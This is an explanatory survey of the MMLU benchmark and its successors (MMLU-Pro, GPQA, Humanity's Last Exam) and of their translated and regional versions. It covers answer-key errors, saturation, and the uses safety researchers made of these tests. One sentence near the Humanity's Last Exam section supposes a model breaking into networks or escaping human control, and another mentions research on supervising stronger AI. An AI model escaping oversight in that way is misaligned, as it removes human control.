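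Two popular safeguards, using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice and keeping the questions private, made no measurable difference to how saturated a test was. The evidence on private questions is weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly, publishing margins of error and deciding in advance when to retire a test.

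They also point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task. That is partly true of MMLU. The leading models now know most of what its exams cover, though some of their scores reflect practice with the format and leaked questions.

### Leaving the leaderboards and launch tables

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro on its Open LLM Leaderboard, less than two months after Mai and Liang published their standardised MMLU scores. Anthropic made the same switch in its results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and Google used MMLU-Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash in December. OpenAI still included the original MMLU when it launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Anthropic and Google continued to report scores on translated versions of MMLU during 2025 to measure how well their models work in other languages.

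Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. With so many to choose from, a company can easily pick the tests on which its model looks best, which was harder when everyone had to report MMLU.

### Who still uses MMLU

MMLU is still useful for comparing small models or models early in training, because their scores are far from the ceiling. Nvidia used it in 2026 to measure the effect of extra training data. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares open models on both MMLU and MMLU-Redux. It needed extra rules to find the final letter in long chains of thought, so scores still depend on the testing program.

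Other researchers use MMLU as a source of questions of known difficulty. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) is about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The researchers ran 49 model versions on the full test and found 1,032 questions that all of them answered correctly. They sampled 1,000 of these so that every model would start from the right answer. The sample leans towards simple factual subjects such as marketing and high-school psychology, and nine of the 57 subjects are missing.

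Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a public table showing which of 13,868 questions each of 71 models got right. Researchers can use it to study whether different models make the same mistakes. All 71 models were marked wrong on one question about a state law on new political candidates. Yue and Vance's results suggest checking the answer key before concluding that the question is hard.

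*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is, with separate estimates for 99 older models, such as Llama 2, and 606 newer ones, such as Llama 3. The two sets had a correlation of 0.83, so the questions that were harder for the older models were mostly also harder for the newer ones.

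## Harder replacements: MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, many of MMLU's questions were too easy for the leading models, most were available online, and some had the wrong answer in the key. Three other tests were designed to avoid these faults in different ways. MMLU-Pro is a rebuilt MMLU with up to ten options per question. GPQA is a small set of new science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author helped create, consists of questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong.

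### Rebuilding MMLU with ten options

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suggested three reasons why MMLU no longer separated the best models. With only four options, a model could find the answer by luck or a shortcut. Most questions needed knowledge but little reasoning, and errors in the key limited the top scores. The team rebuilt the test in four steps:

1. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 and gave the questions to eight small models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. If more than four of the eight answered a question correctly, they dropped it. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, ranging from 16% in mathematics to 60% in business.
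2. They added harder questions from a website of worked science and engineering problems and from two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten.
4. Experts checked the answers and removed unsuitable questions, such as those that needed a picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro then looked for "wrong" options that might be right, and experts decided on each one.

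The finished test has 12,032 questions, and 83% of them have ten options. The law, health, history and philosophy questions all come from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions come from the website.

The experts found 350 wrong answers, about 4%, in the MMLU questions that remained after the first step. Gema and colleagues' estimate implies only about 200 in all of MMLU, so the two teams probably judged answers differently. Removing easy questions also raises the share of questions with wrong answers. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question looks hard and stays in the test.

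### Lower scores and more reasoning

Models scored between 16 and 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The team also compared direct answers with chain of thought on both tests (scores in percent):

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
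| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. By the usual correction for guessing, going from four options to ten would lower GPT-4o's score by about 2 points and Gemma 7B's by about 7, but with chain of thought their scores fell by 16 and 29. The rest must come mainly from harder questions and more plausible wrong options. Gemma's drop is also somewhat exaggerated, because it was one of the eight models the team used to decide which questions were too easy.

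MMLU-Pro separated the leading models better. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro, far more than sampling error could explain. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the wrong options, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave it no advantage. It might have been a handicap, if the model wrote options that it was itself likely to choose.

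The MMLU-Pro team wrote that chain of thought hurts performance on MMLU, but their results are mixed. It helped two of the five models slightly, made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo, and lowered the scores of the two smallest models by almost four points each. On MMLU-Pro it helped all five, by between 3.9 and 19.1 points, which is good evidence that the new test requires more reasoning.

MMLU-Pro scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points and at most 3.7, compared with 4 or 5 points and at most 11 on MMLU. The choice between direct answers and chain of thought still mattered much more, changing GPT-4o's score by 19 points.

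### Wrong options that were right

A model asked to write six plausible wrong answers to a question will sometimes write a correct one. During the review, experts found and removed 1,953 options on MMLU questions that were marked wrong but were correct, most of them generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The experts relied on Gemini to flag suspicious options, so any correct ones it missed could have stayed in the test marked as wrong.

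Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found an example. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Land and Bikel used this version of its formula:

P(model gives the official answer) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A very weak model gives the official answer with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the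 answer is wrong or disputable.

They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. MMLU-Pro was not one of the seven, but a benchmark called JudgeBench reuses some of its questions. One, originally from MMLU's virology section, asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. MMLU's answer is that the virus triggers apoptosis, the cell's self-destruct process. GPT-4 Turbo added the option that the virus makes the cell explode by replicating rapidly. That describes lysis, which textbooks also cite as the most common way, so the new version has two defensible answers, while the original four options included only one.

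Another question has a wrong answer in the key. A hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the test-taker has to calculate the length of the curved path to the ground. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is one of the options, but the key gives 198.7. SciBench, the original source, had the right answer, so the error arose when Wang and colleagues converted the problem to multiple choice.

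Land and Bikel analysed 97 JudgeBench questions taken from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14 of them. The share is probably lower in MMLU-Pro as a whole, because JudgeBench kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Wang and colleagues' experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 2% of them to errors in the answer key, which would be about half a percent of all the questions in the test.

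Extra options can be defensible answers even when they are taken from existing text. In *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), the extra options came from other questions, and two reviewers checked a sample of 200 questions. One judged both the official answer and a borrowed option defensible in 43 questions, and the other in 15. Neither reviewer was a specialist in the subjects, and half the sample had already been flagged as suspicious, so these numbers don't give an error rate for the whole test.

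### GPQA's search-resistant questions

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. They paid people who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry to write new questions, whereas MMLU's makers had collected theirs from the web. Other experts in the same field tried each question and suggested corrections. Then skilled people from other fields tried it with unrestricted web access, typically spending more than half an hour on it.

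*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the outsiders scored 34% on the 448 questions, only nine points better than guessing among four options. It also reports that the experts judged about 74% of the questions to have an objective answer. That left many doubtful questions, so developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders did not.

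GPQA was also meant to help safety researchers study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Experiments on this need questions whose answers the supervisor can't just look up.

The strict checking seems to have worked. Land and Bikel analysed 165 Diamond questions and found only six on which stronger models tended to move away from the official answer. They lacked the expertise to say whether those six answers were wrong. The question writers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting, so the models may just have been misled by them.

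Because of this care, the test is very small. At a score of 90%, the standard error on 198 questions is 2.1 points, so a gap of one or two points between the best models means little. GPQA also covers only three sciences, which makes it a poor substitute for MMLU as a test of general knowledge.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks said the idea for Humanity's Last Exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, built the test with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. They announced an open call for questions in September 2024 and released the test in January 2025. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed.

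Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) entered each question on a website, which immediately tried it on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse than chance. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000.

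About 41% of the finished test is mathematics, and only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The organisers kept some questions private. Scale Labs explained that if a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably trained on them. In April 2025 the organisers also removed questions that were easy to look up. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, they looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, checked them by hand, and cut the test from about 3,000 questions to 2,500.

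When the exam launched, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 9.4%. Models were also overconfident, with calibration errors of 80% or more. Both results are partly due to how the questions were chosen, since the organisers had removed those that leading models answered correctly. Even a model that is fairly well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions chosen because models got them wrong.

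### Disputed answers

The selection also let in wrong answers, for the same reason as in MMLU-Pro. If a contributor's answer is wrong, models that give the right one appear to fail, and the question passes. Phan and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 got past the models. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. The reviewers then had to find the wrong answers among questions chosen for being obscure.

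The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam missed many errors. When Phan and colleagues had experts re-examine the public questions, the experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time, and about 18% of the time in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't always mean that the official answer is wrong, but if it did, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85% on the whole exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, a finding the exam's organisers partly confirmed.

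Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the test with a revised version, published in *HLE-Verified*. Most of them work at Alibaba, whose models are tested on the exam, so the company has an interest in the outcome as well as the expertise to check the questions. The organisers made their own revision, HLE-Rolling. For the version of September 17, 2026, they corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder held-out ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Days later they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

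### How long each test lasted

MMLU remained useful for comparing the best models for about four years. Its successors have had less time:

| Test | Released | Best score at release (%) | Later score (%) | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 48.9 | 91.8 (o1, Dec 2024) | 4 years 3 months |
| GPQA | Nov 2023 | 39 | 91.9 (Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025; Diamond) | 2 years |
| MMLU-Pro | Jun 2024 | 72.6 | about 91 (2026) | about 2 years |
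| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 9.4 | 59.0 (Claude Mythos 5, Jun 2026) | 1 year 5 months |

The MMLU-Pro figure is approximate and comes from Codesota's tracking page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last score comes from Anthropic's launch table, as listed on LLM Reference's *Humanity's Last Exam* page. It rises to 64.5% when the model can use tools.

Tests with lower starting scores didn't last much longer, because models improved on them faster. The best score rose by about 10 points a year on MMLU, 26 on GPQA and 36 on Humanity's Last Exam. Points aren't equivalent across the tests, and developers began training models to reason at length only in 2024, so part of the difference arose because the newer tests appeared during a period of faster progress. MMLU-Pro had the least room for improvement from the start, because the best model already scored 73%.

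Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. That was slightly too early for models without tools. The February 2026 paper *Watson & Holmes* gives the top score on the public leaderboard as about 38%. Phan and colleagues also softened their description of the test, from "the final" benchmark of its kind to "an expert-level" one in the abstract of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature* a year later.

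The exam can still rank the best models. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Fable's eight-point lead is about four times the standard error of the difference. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original exam, because the organisers selected and cleaned the questions again.

### A capability test from a safety organisation

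Mantas Mazeika, another MMLU author, also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam. Like MMLU, the exam is not a test of safety. It is arguably further from one, since its largest subject is mathematics and the MMLU team had at least singled out law and morality as important for alignment.

This time the makers stated a public purpose from the start. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the exam was meant to inform research and policymaking by giving people a better understanding of what the leading models can do. That fits the motive Hendrycks later gave for MMLU, to make researchers take the speed of progress seriously. The statement is good evidence that by 2025 he saw measuring capabilities as part of safety work, but weaker evidence that he thought so in 2020.

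UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam* page shows that the British government's open collection of model tests includes the exam, which suggests that governments pay attention to it. Being in the collection makes the exam easier for officials to use, but it doesn't show that any policy has depended on a score.

Developers can use the same scores as a target. A 2026 University of Sydney article compared their work on such leaderboards to cramming for an exam. Evaluating Evals' *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* describes the test as designed to "push AI capabilities" beyond the limits of MMLU. Its makers said they wanted to measure capabilities rather than push them, but a public leaderboard with very low starting scores gives companies an obvious way to advertise progress.

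The exam's makers acknowledged that a high score would show expert knowledge on questions with fixed answers, but not an ability to do research independently or act as an agent. Policymakers worried about AI risk would need other tests to learn, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or escape human control.

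## Translated and regional versions

MMLU is in English, and many of its questions come from American exams. To test models in other languages, researchers can translate MMLU, so that a model takes the same test in every language, or build a new exam from local sources, such as Korean licensing tests. A translated test shows how much a model's score drops when the language changes, while a local exam also tests whether the model knows what people in that country learn.

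### OpenAI's translations

For GPT-4's launch in March 2023, OpenAI translated MMLU with Microsoft's Azure Translate. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier language model had scored in English. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) lists some of the results: 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. Most of GPT-4's training text was in English, so its drop of only eight points in Welsh is good evidence that a model can learn a subject in one language and answer questions about it in another.

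Some of those eight points may reflect translation errors rather than the model's weakness in Welsh. OpenAI conceded that the machine translations were imperfect, and in 2024 it paid professional translators to put the test into 14 languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Yoruba. In the system card for its o1 model, a report on the model's safety and abilities, OpenAI said that using human translators gave it more confidence in the results, especially for languages like Yoruba that have little text online. It published the translations as MMMLU (Multilingual MMLU), which created another way for MMLU's questions to end up in training data.

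### Translation errors

Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much machine translation lowers GPT-4's scores. They gave it the questions from three MMLU subjects (Miscellaneous, Philosophy and US Foreign Policy) in English and in a Spanish translation by Azure. It answered 92.2% of the 1,194 questions correctly in English and 88.2% in Spanish.

They then examined the 69 questions that GPT-4 got right only in English, and found translation problems in 59 of them. One question asks for an English landscape painter, and the answer is John Constable. Azure had translated his name as "Juan Alguacil" (an *alguacil* is a kind of constable), and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Another asks about the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for the rapid growth of the US population. Spanish has no equivalent, so the literal translation suggests arithmetic.

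When the team corrected the translations, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 questions correctly. That would raise its Spanish score to 91.0% and remove about 70% of the gap with English. The true share is probably lower, because the team reran only questions that GPT-4 had failed, and GPT-4 may have got some right by luck the second time. ChatGPT's translations had fewer problems, and correcting them fixed only about a quarter of the failures.

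Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in Latvian, where human editing of the machine translations led to a slight but not statistically significant improvement. But they used only 112 questions, so a three-point improvement would have meant three or four more correct answers.

Machine translation can also raise scores. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) tested GPT-4o on MMLU's clinical questions in 11 African languages. In nine of them, the model scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one, by eight points or more in Igbo, Sesotho and Tsonga. In Amharic it scored six points lower. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better on machine-translated Yoruba. They suggest that models learn such languages largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data.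 If so, a high score in Yoruba may partly measure how well a model reads machine-translated text.

### American law and history in other languages

A good translator can fix a mistranslated name, but even a perfect translation keeps the original's subject matter. The answer to MMLU's question about the man who fires through his neighbour's window, for example, depends on how American law defines the different kinds of homicide. A model that applied Turkish law to a Turkish translation of the question could be marked wrong.

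History questions have a different problem. A question about the causes of the American Civil War has the same answer in any language, but a model that answers it correctly in Turkish has shown only that it understands Turkish and knows some American history. It may still not know how the Turkish Republic was founded.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

Singh and colleagues tried to measure this cultural bias. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had 200 professional and volunteer annotators review the English originals. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required any of three kinds of knowledge:

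- Cultural knowledge covers the beliefs, customs and art of a particular group.
- Geographic knowledge covers facts about a particular region.
- Dialect knowledge covers slang and other expressions from one variety of English.

At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if half or more of them chose it. The team called a question culturally sensitive if it had any of the three labels.

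By this definition, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. These questions most commonly required geographic knowledge, and hardly any depended on dialect alone. Among the questions tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States, while 4% concerned South Asian culture and 1.1% African culture.

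The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, 35% of those in the social sciences and about 3% of those in STEM. This problem therefore affects a translated humanities test far more than a translated physics test.

The 28% is an average that weights every subject equally. The share across all MMLU questions is probably higher, because some of the most affected subjects are large. The annotators marked every question they saw in Moral Scenarios, which makes up 1.8% of the sample but 6.4% of the full test. Its instructions are to judge by American moral standards, although many of its stories could take place anywhere.

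The labels also depend on a broad idea of culture. More than 80% of the philosophy questions received a label, yet Plaza and colleagues had chosen philosophy for their Spanish experiment as an example of universal content. Both views are defensible, since anyone can study Kant, but a philosophy exam written in Beijing would probably include more Confucius.

### Rankings on sensitive and neutral questions

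Singh and colleagues combined these labels with better translations to make Global-MMLU, which has all of MMLU's questions in 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or edited the questions in 14 of the languages. The team hired editors for four of these, who changed 38.5% of the machine translations they reviewed, and took the translations for the other ten from MMMLU. Volunteers edited some of the machine translations in another 11 languages, and the last 16 are entirely machine-translated.

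The team ranked 14 models in each language on the whole annotated sample, then on the neutral questions and on the sensitive ones. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones, most by a single place. Models from Cohere, whose research lab led the study, tended to rise on the sensitive questions in several languages.

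The team's comparison can't establish its conclusion that cultural bias distorts rankings. Neutral questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so the ranking on them would resemble the overall ranking even if the team had assigned the labels at random. The two sets also cover different fields. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while STEM makes up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is better at history than at physics would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, whatever it knew about particular cultures.

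The large open models averaged 66.8% on the culturally sensitive questions and 61.6% on the neutral ones, a gap that Singh and colleagues attribute to models' strength in the humanities and social sciences. But models did better on the neutral questions in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language. Comparing sensitive and neutral questions within the same subject would better test whether culture changes the rankings.

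### Exams from local sources

Other researchers built new tests from local questions. The table lists four of them, with the best score on each when it was released. Newer models are much stronger.

| Test | Language | Questions | Subjects | Main sources | Best score at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese | 11,528 | 67 | Freely available exam material, mostly PDFs | 71.0 (GPT-4) |
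| KMMLU | Korean | 35,030 | 45 | Licensing, civil service and university entrance exams | 59.95 (GPT-4) |
| ArabicMMLU | Arabic | 14,575 | 40 | School and other exams from eight countries | 72.5 (GPT-4) |
| TurkishMMLU | Turkish | 10,032 | 9 | The education ministry's online learning platform | 83.1 (GPT-4o) |

An Indonesian version, IndoMMLU, came out in 2023. The paper's title gives the main result, that language models could pass only Indonesia's primary school exams.

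*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 16 subjects specific to China, such as driving rules and food culture. Some of the answers would be wrong elsewhere, and a test of ancient Chinese could hardly come from a translation. GPT-4 beat Baichuan2, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, in most subjects. Baichuan2 won in eight, six of them specific to China. The other two, arts and philosophy, had a lot of Chinese content.

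*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than HyperCLOVA X, a model built for Korean, on the whole test, but in Korean history HyperCLOVA X scored 44% and GPT-4 35%. The team also compared 450 KMMLU questions with 570 machine-translated MMLU questions. About a fifth of the KMMLU questions required knowledge of Korean culture, geography or law, which the translated questions did not test. The KMMLU questions also read much more naturally.

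Most of KMMLU still tests general knowledge, and training on Korean text alone was poor preparation for it. Polyglot-Ko, a Korean model with 12.8 billion parameters, scored 29.3%, barely above chance. Llama 2 70B scored 40.3%, although only 0.06% of its training text was Korean. Llama 2 was larger and had trained on about ten times as much text, most of it in English. Some of what it learned evidently carried over to the Korean questions.

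In *ArabicMMLU*, Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 72.5% on their exam, compared with the 80% that OpenAI had reported for MMLU translated into Arabic. They suggested that the larger amount of Arab-specific content in their exam might explain the difference. Their results give little support to this, because GPT-4 scored lower on the STEM questions (70.2%), which have little local content, than on the humanities questions (73.2%). The two tests also differ in difficulty, the number of answer options and whether the model saw solved examples.

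ArabicMMLU shows how a model's scores differ between Arab countries. On subjects with local content, such as law, history and driving rules, the Arabic model Jais scored 63.8% on Palestinian questions and 33.1% on Moroccan ones. About two fifths of the test comes from Jordan and only 2% from Morocco, so the overall score is a poor guide to how useful a model would be to a Moroccan lawyer.

Local content isn't always hard for foreign models. *TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 900 of its high-school questions. The model scored 95.3% on the social sciences and humanities, a group that includes Turkish history, and 59.0% on mathematics. Perhaps school textbooks cover the parts of a country's history that are best documented online, while the Korean team had deliberately chosen exam questions that many test-takers got wrong.

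### Comparing languages

GPT-4 scored 72.5% on ArabicMMLU and about 60% on KMMLU, but these scores don't show that it was better at Arabic than at Korean. ArabicMMLU includes many primary school questions, while some of KMMLU's questions come from licensing exams that require nine years' experience in an industry. Singh and colleagues defend translation on the grounds that local exams usually cover one language or a few and don't provide a common standard for comparing languages. INCLUDE collects local exams in 44 languages, but its questions still differ from one country to the next.

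A tester needs the same questions in Swahili and English to measure how much worse a model is in Swahili. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. The neutral ones are better for comparing languages if the translations are equally good. Testing whether a model knows Kenyan law still requires a Kenyan exam.

### How the testing program affects a regional score

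*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows how much a regional score can depend on details of the test procedure. It presents two multiple-choice tests. One has more than 250,000 questions from 15 years of Taiwan's national exams, and the other has 1,696 questions on everyday life, such as the rules about drinking water on the metro.

The example answer in the team's first prompt contained 甲, the character Taiwanese people use to label the first item in a list. Mistral-Large, a model with 675 billion parameters, copied the example and answered with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 instead of A, B, C and D. The program couldn't read these answers, and the model came last with 58.2%. When the team rewrote the prompt, the model scored 83.9% and came first. The same flaw affected only 17 of the 60,389 answers from another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

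How the scoring program found the answer in a model's reply mattered even more. On one set of civics questions, a model scored 20.8% when the program searched its free-form reply for a letter and 93.9% when the prompt told it to put the letter in a marked box. The public leaderboard originally accepted both kinds of answer, which favoured models that ignored the format. In October 2026 the team began counting only boxed answers, and 49 of the 215 published scores changed by more than ten points.

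The stricter rule can understate what local models know. TAIDE, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for Taiwan, scored 16.5% on a sample of the national exams because it used the box in fewer than a third of its answers. Under the lenient rule it scored 47.9%. Someone choosing a model for Taiwanese users could wrongly conclude from the stricter score that TAIDE knew almost nothing about the subjects. The team now publishes both scores.

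The project gives some of the clearest evidence that local training adds local knowledge. A Taiwan-tuned version of Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters scored 46.2% on everyday life, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B (46.9%), though it scored 20 points lower on the national exams. Both models nearly always put their answers in the box, so format problems had little effect on the comparison. Across all models, however, those that did well on the exams usually knew more about daily life in Taiwan too, and the two tests ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97).

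### Room left at the top

Anthropic and Google still reported scores on translated versions of MMLU in 2025. These versions keep the wrong answers in the original's answer key, which limit top scores at least as much as they do on the original. The translations can still distinguish between models in languages where scores are lower. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o scored 89.8% on MMLU's clinical questions in English but 41.1% on a machine translation of them into Bambara, a language of Mali.

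New local questions may not stay difficult for long either. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues selected their everyday questions so that seven open models would score between 47% and 75%. By October 14, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above 75%. The best scores were 91.6% on the everyday questions and 96.4% on the national exams, and Google's Gemini models held the top three places on both.

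## What AI safety work gained from MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped MMLU would lead to models with a better grasp of law and morality, but safety researchers mostly found other uses for it. They asked forecasters to predict how models would score on it. They also used it to check whether supposed safety tests really measured general ability, and whether removing dangerous knowledge from a model had damaged its other abilities. International reports for governments cited MMLU scores to show how fast models were improving.

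### Forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's authors, opened a contest with his Berkeley research group to see how fast forecasters expected AI to improve. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how confident they were as well as how accurate. These are the results for 2022, in percent:

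| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MMLU score, from DeepMind's Chinchilla, was outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the forecast in December 2021, four months after the contest opened.

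Steinhardt concluded that capabilities were advancing significantly faster than forecasters had expected. He had expected even slower progress than they had, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have made less accurate predictions still, though nobody had recorded any. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one of the four tests, the one with altered images. He found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was advancing slowly while capabilities advanced quickly. A single test of image recognition is weak evidence about safety in general, but the evidence on capabilities was stronger.

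The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark over four years. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could give. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result in his own forecast. Steinhardt responded to such doubts by citing a separate group of forecasters, whom he had paid about $2,500 and who faced no such limit. Their forecasts were also far too low, but he had asked them only about MATH.

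The MATH result was more dramatic, at almost four times the forecast. But that score came from Google's Minerva, which was released on the day of the deadline. If Google had waited a day, the MATH record would have stayed at about 7%, below the forecast, and MMLU would have been the only benchmark with a result outside the forecasters' range. So, at least in the first year, MMLU provided evidence that MATH alone could not.

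The second year went better for some forecasters. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several sets of predictions with GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its range. In his own forecast that month, Steinhardt gave a 34% chance of a score at least as high as GPT-4's. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. He had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models, not from techniques aimed at MMLU.

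Forecasters in other contests also underestimated progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the eventual MMLU outcome a 7.2% probability, and the experts gave it 25%. They also underestimated progress on MATH, and the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

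One participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, so the contest influenced at least one forecaster, though the figures cited were for MATH, not MMLU. Participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not consistently hold any particular view of long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmark scores did not show whose fears about AI were justified.

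Forecasters have since moved to harder tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025 that used benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The survey's median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results.

### Separating safety from capability

If a new model does better on a safety test, it may be safer, or it may just be better at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these apart in *Safetywashing*, named after their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks suggested the study, and two of his MMLU co-authors, Basart and Mazeika, worked on it.

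Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. A model's result on this combination is its capabilities score. The combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results.
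3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Where necessary they reversed a test's scale so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

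| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of common moral judgements | 82.2 |
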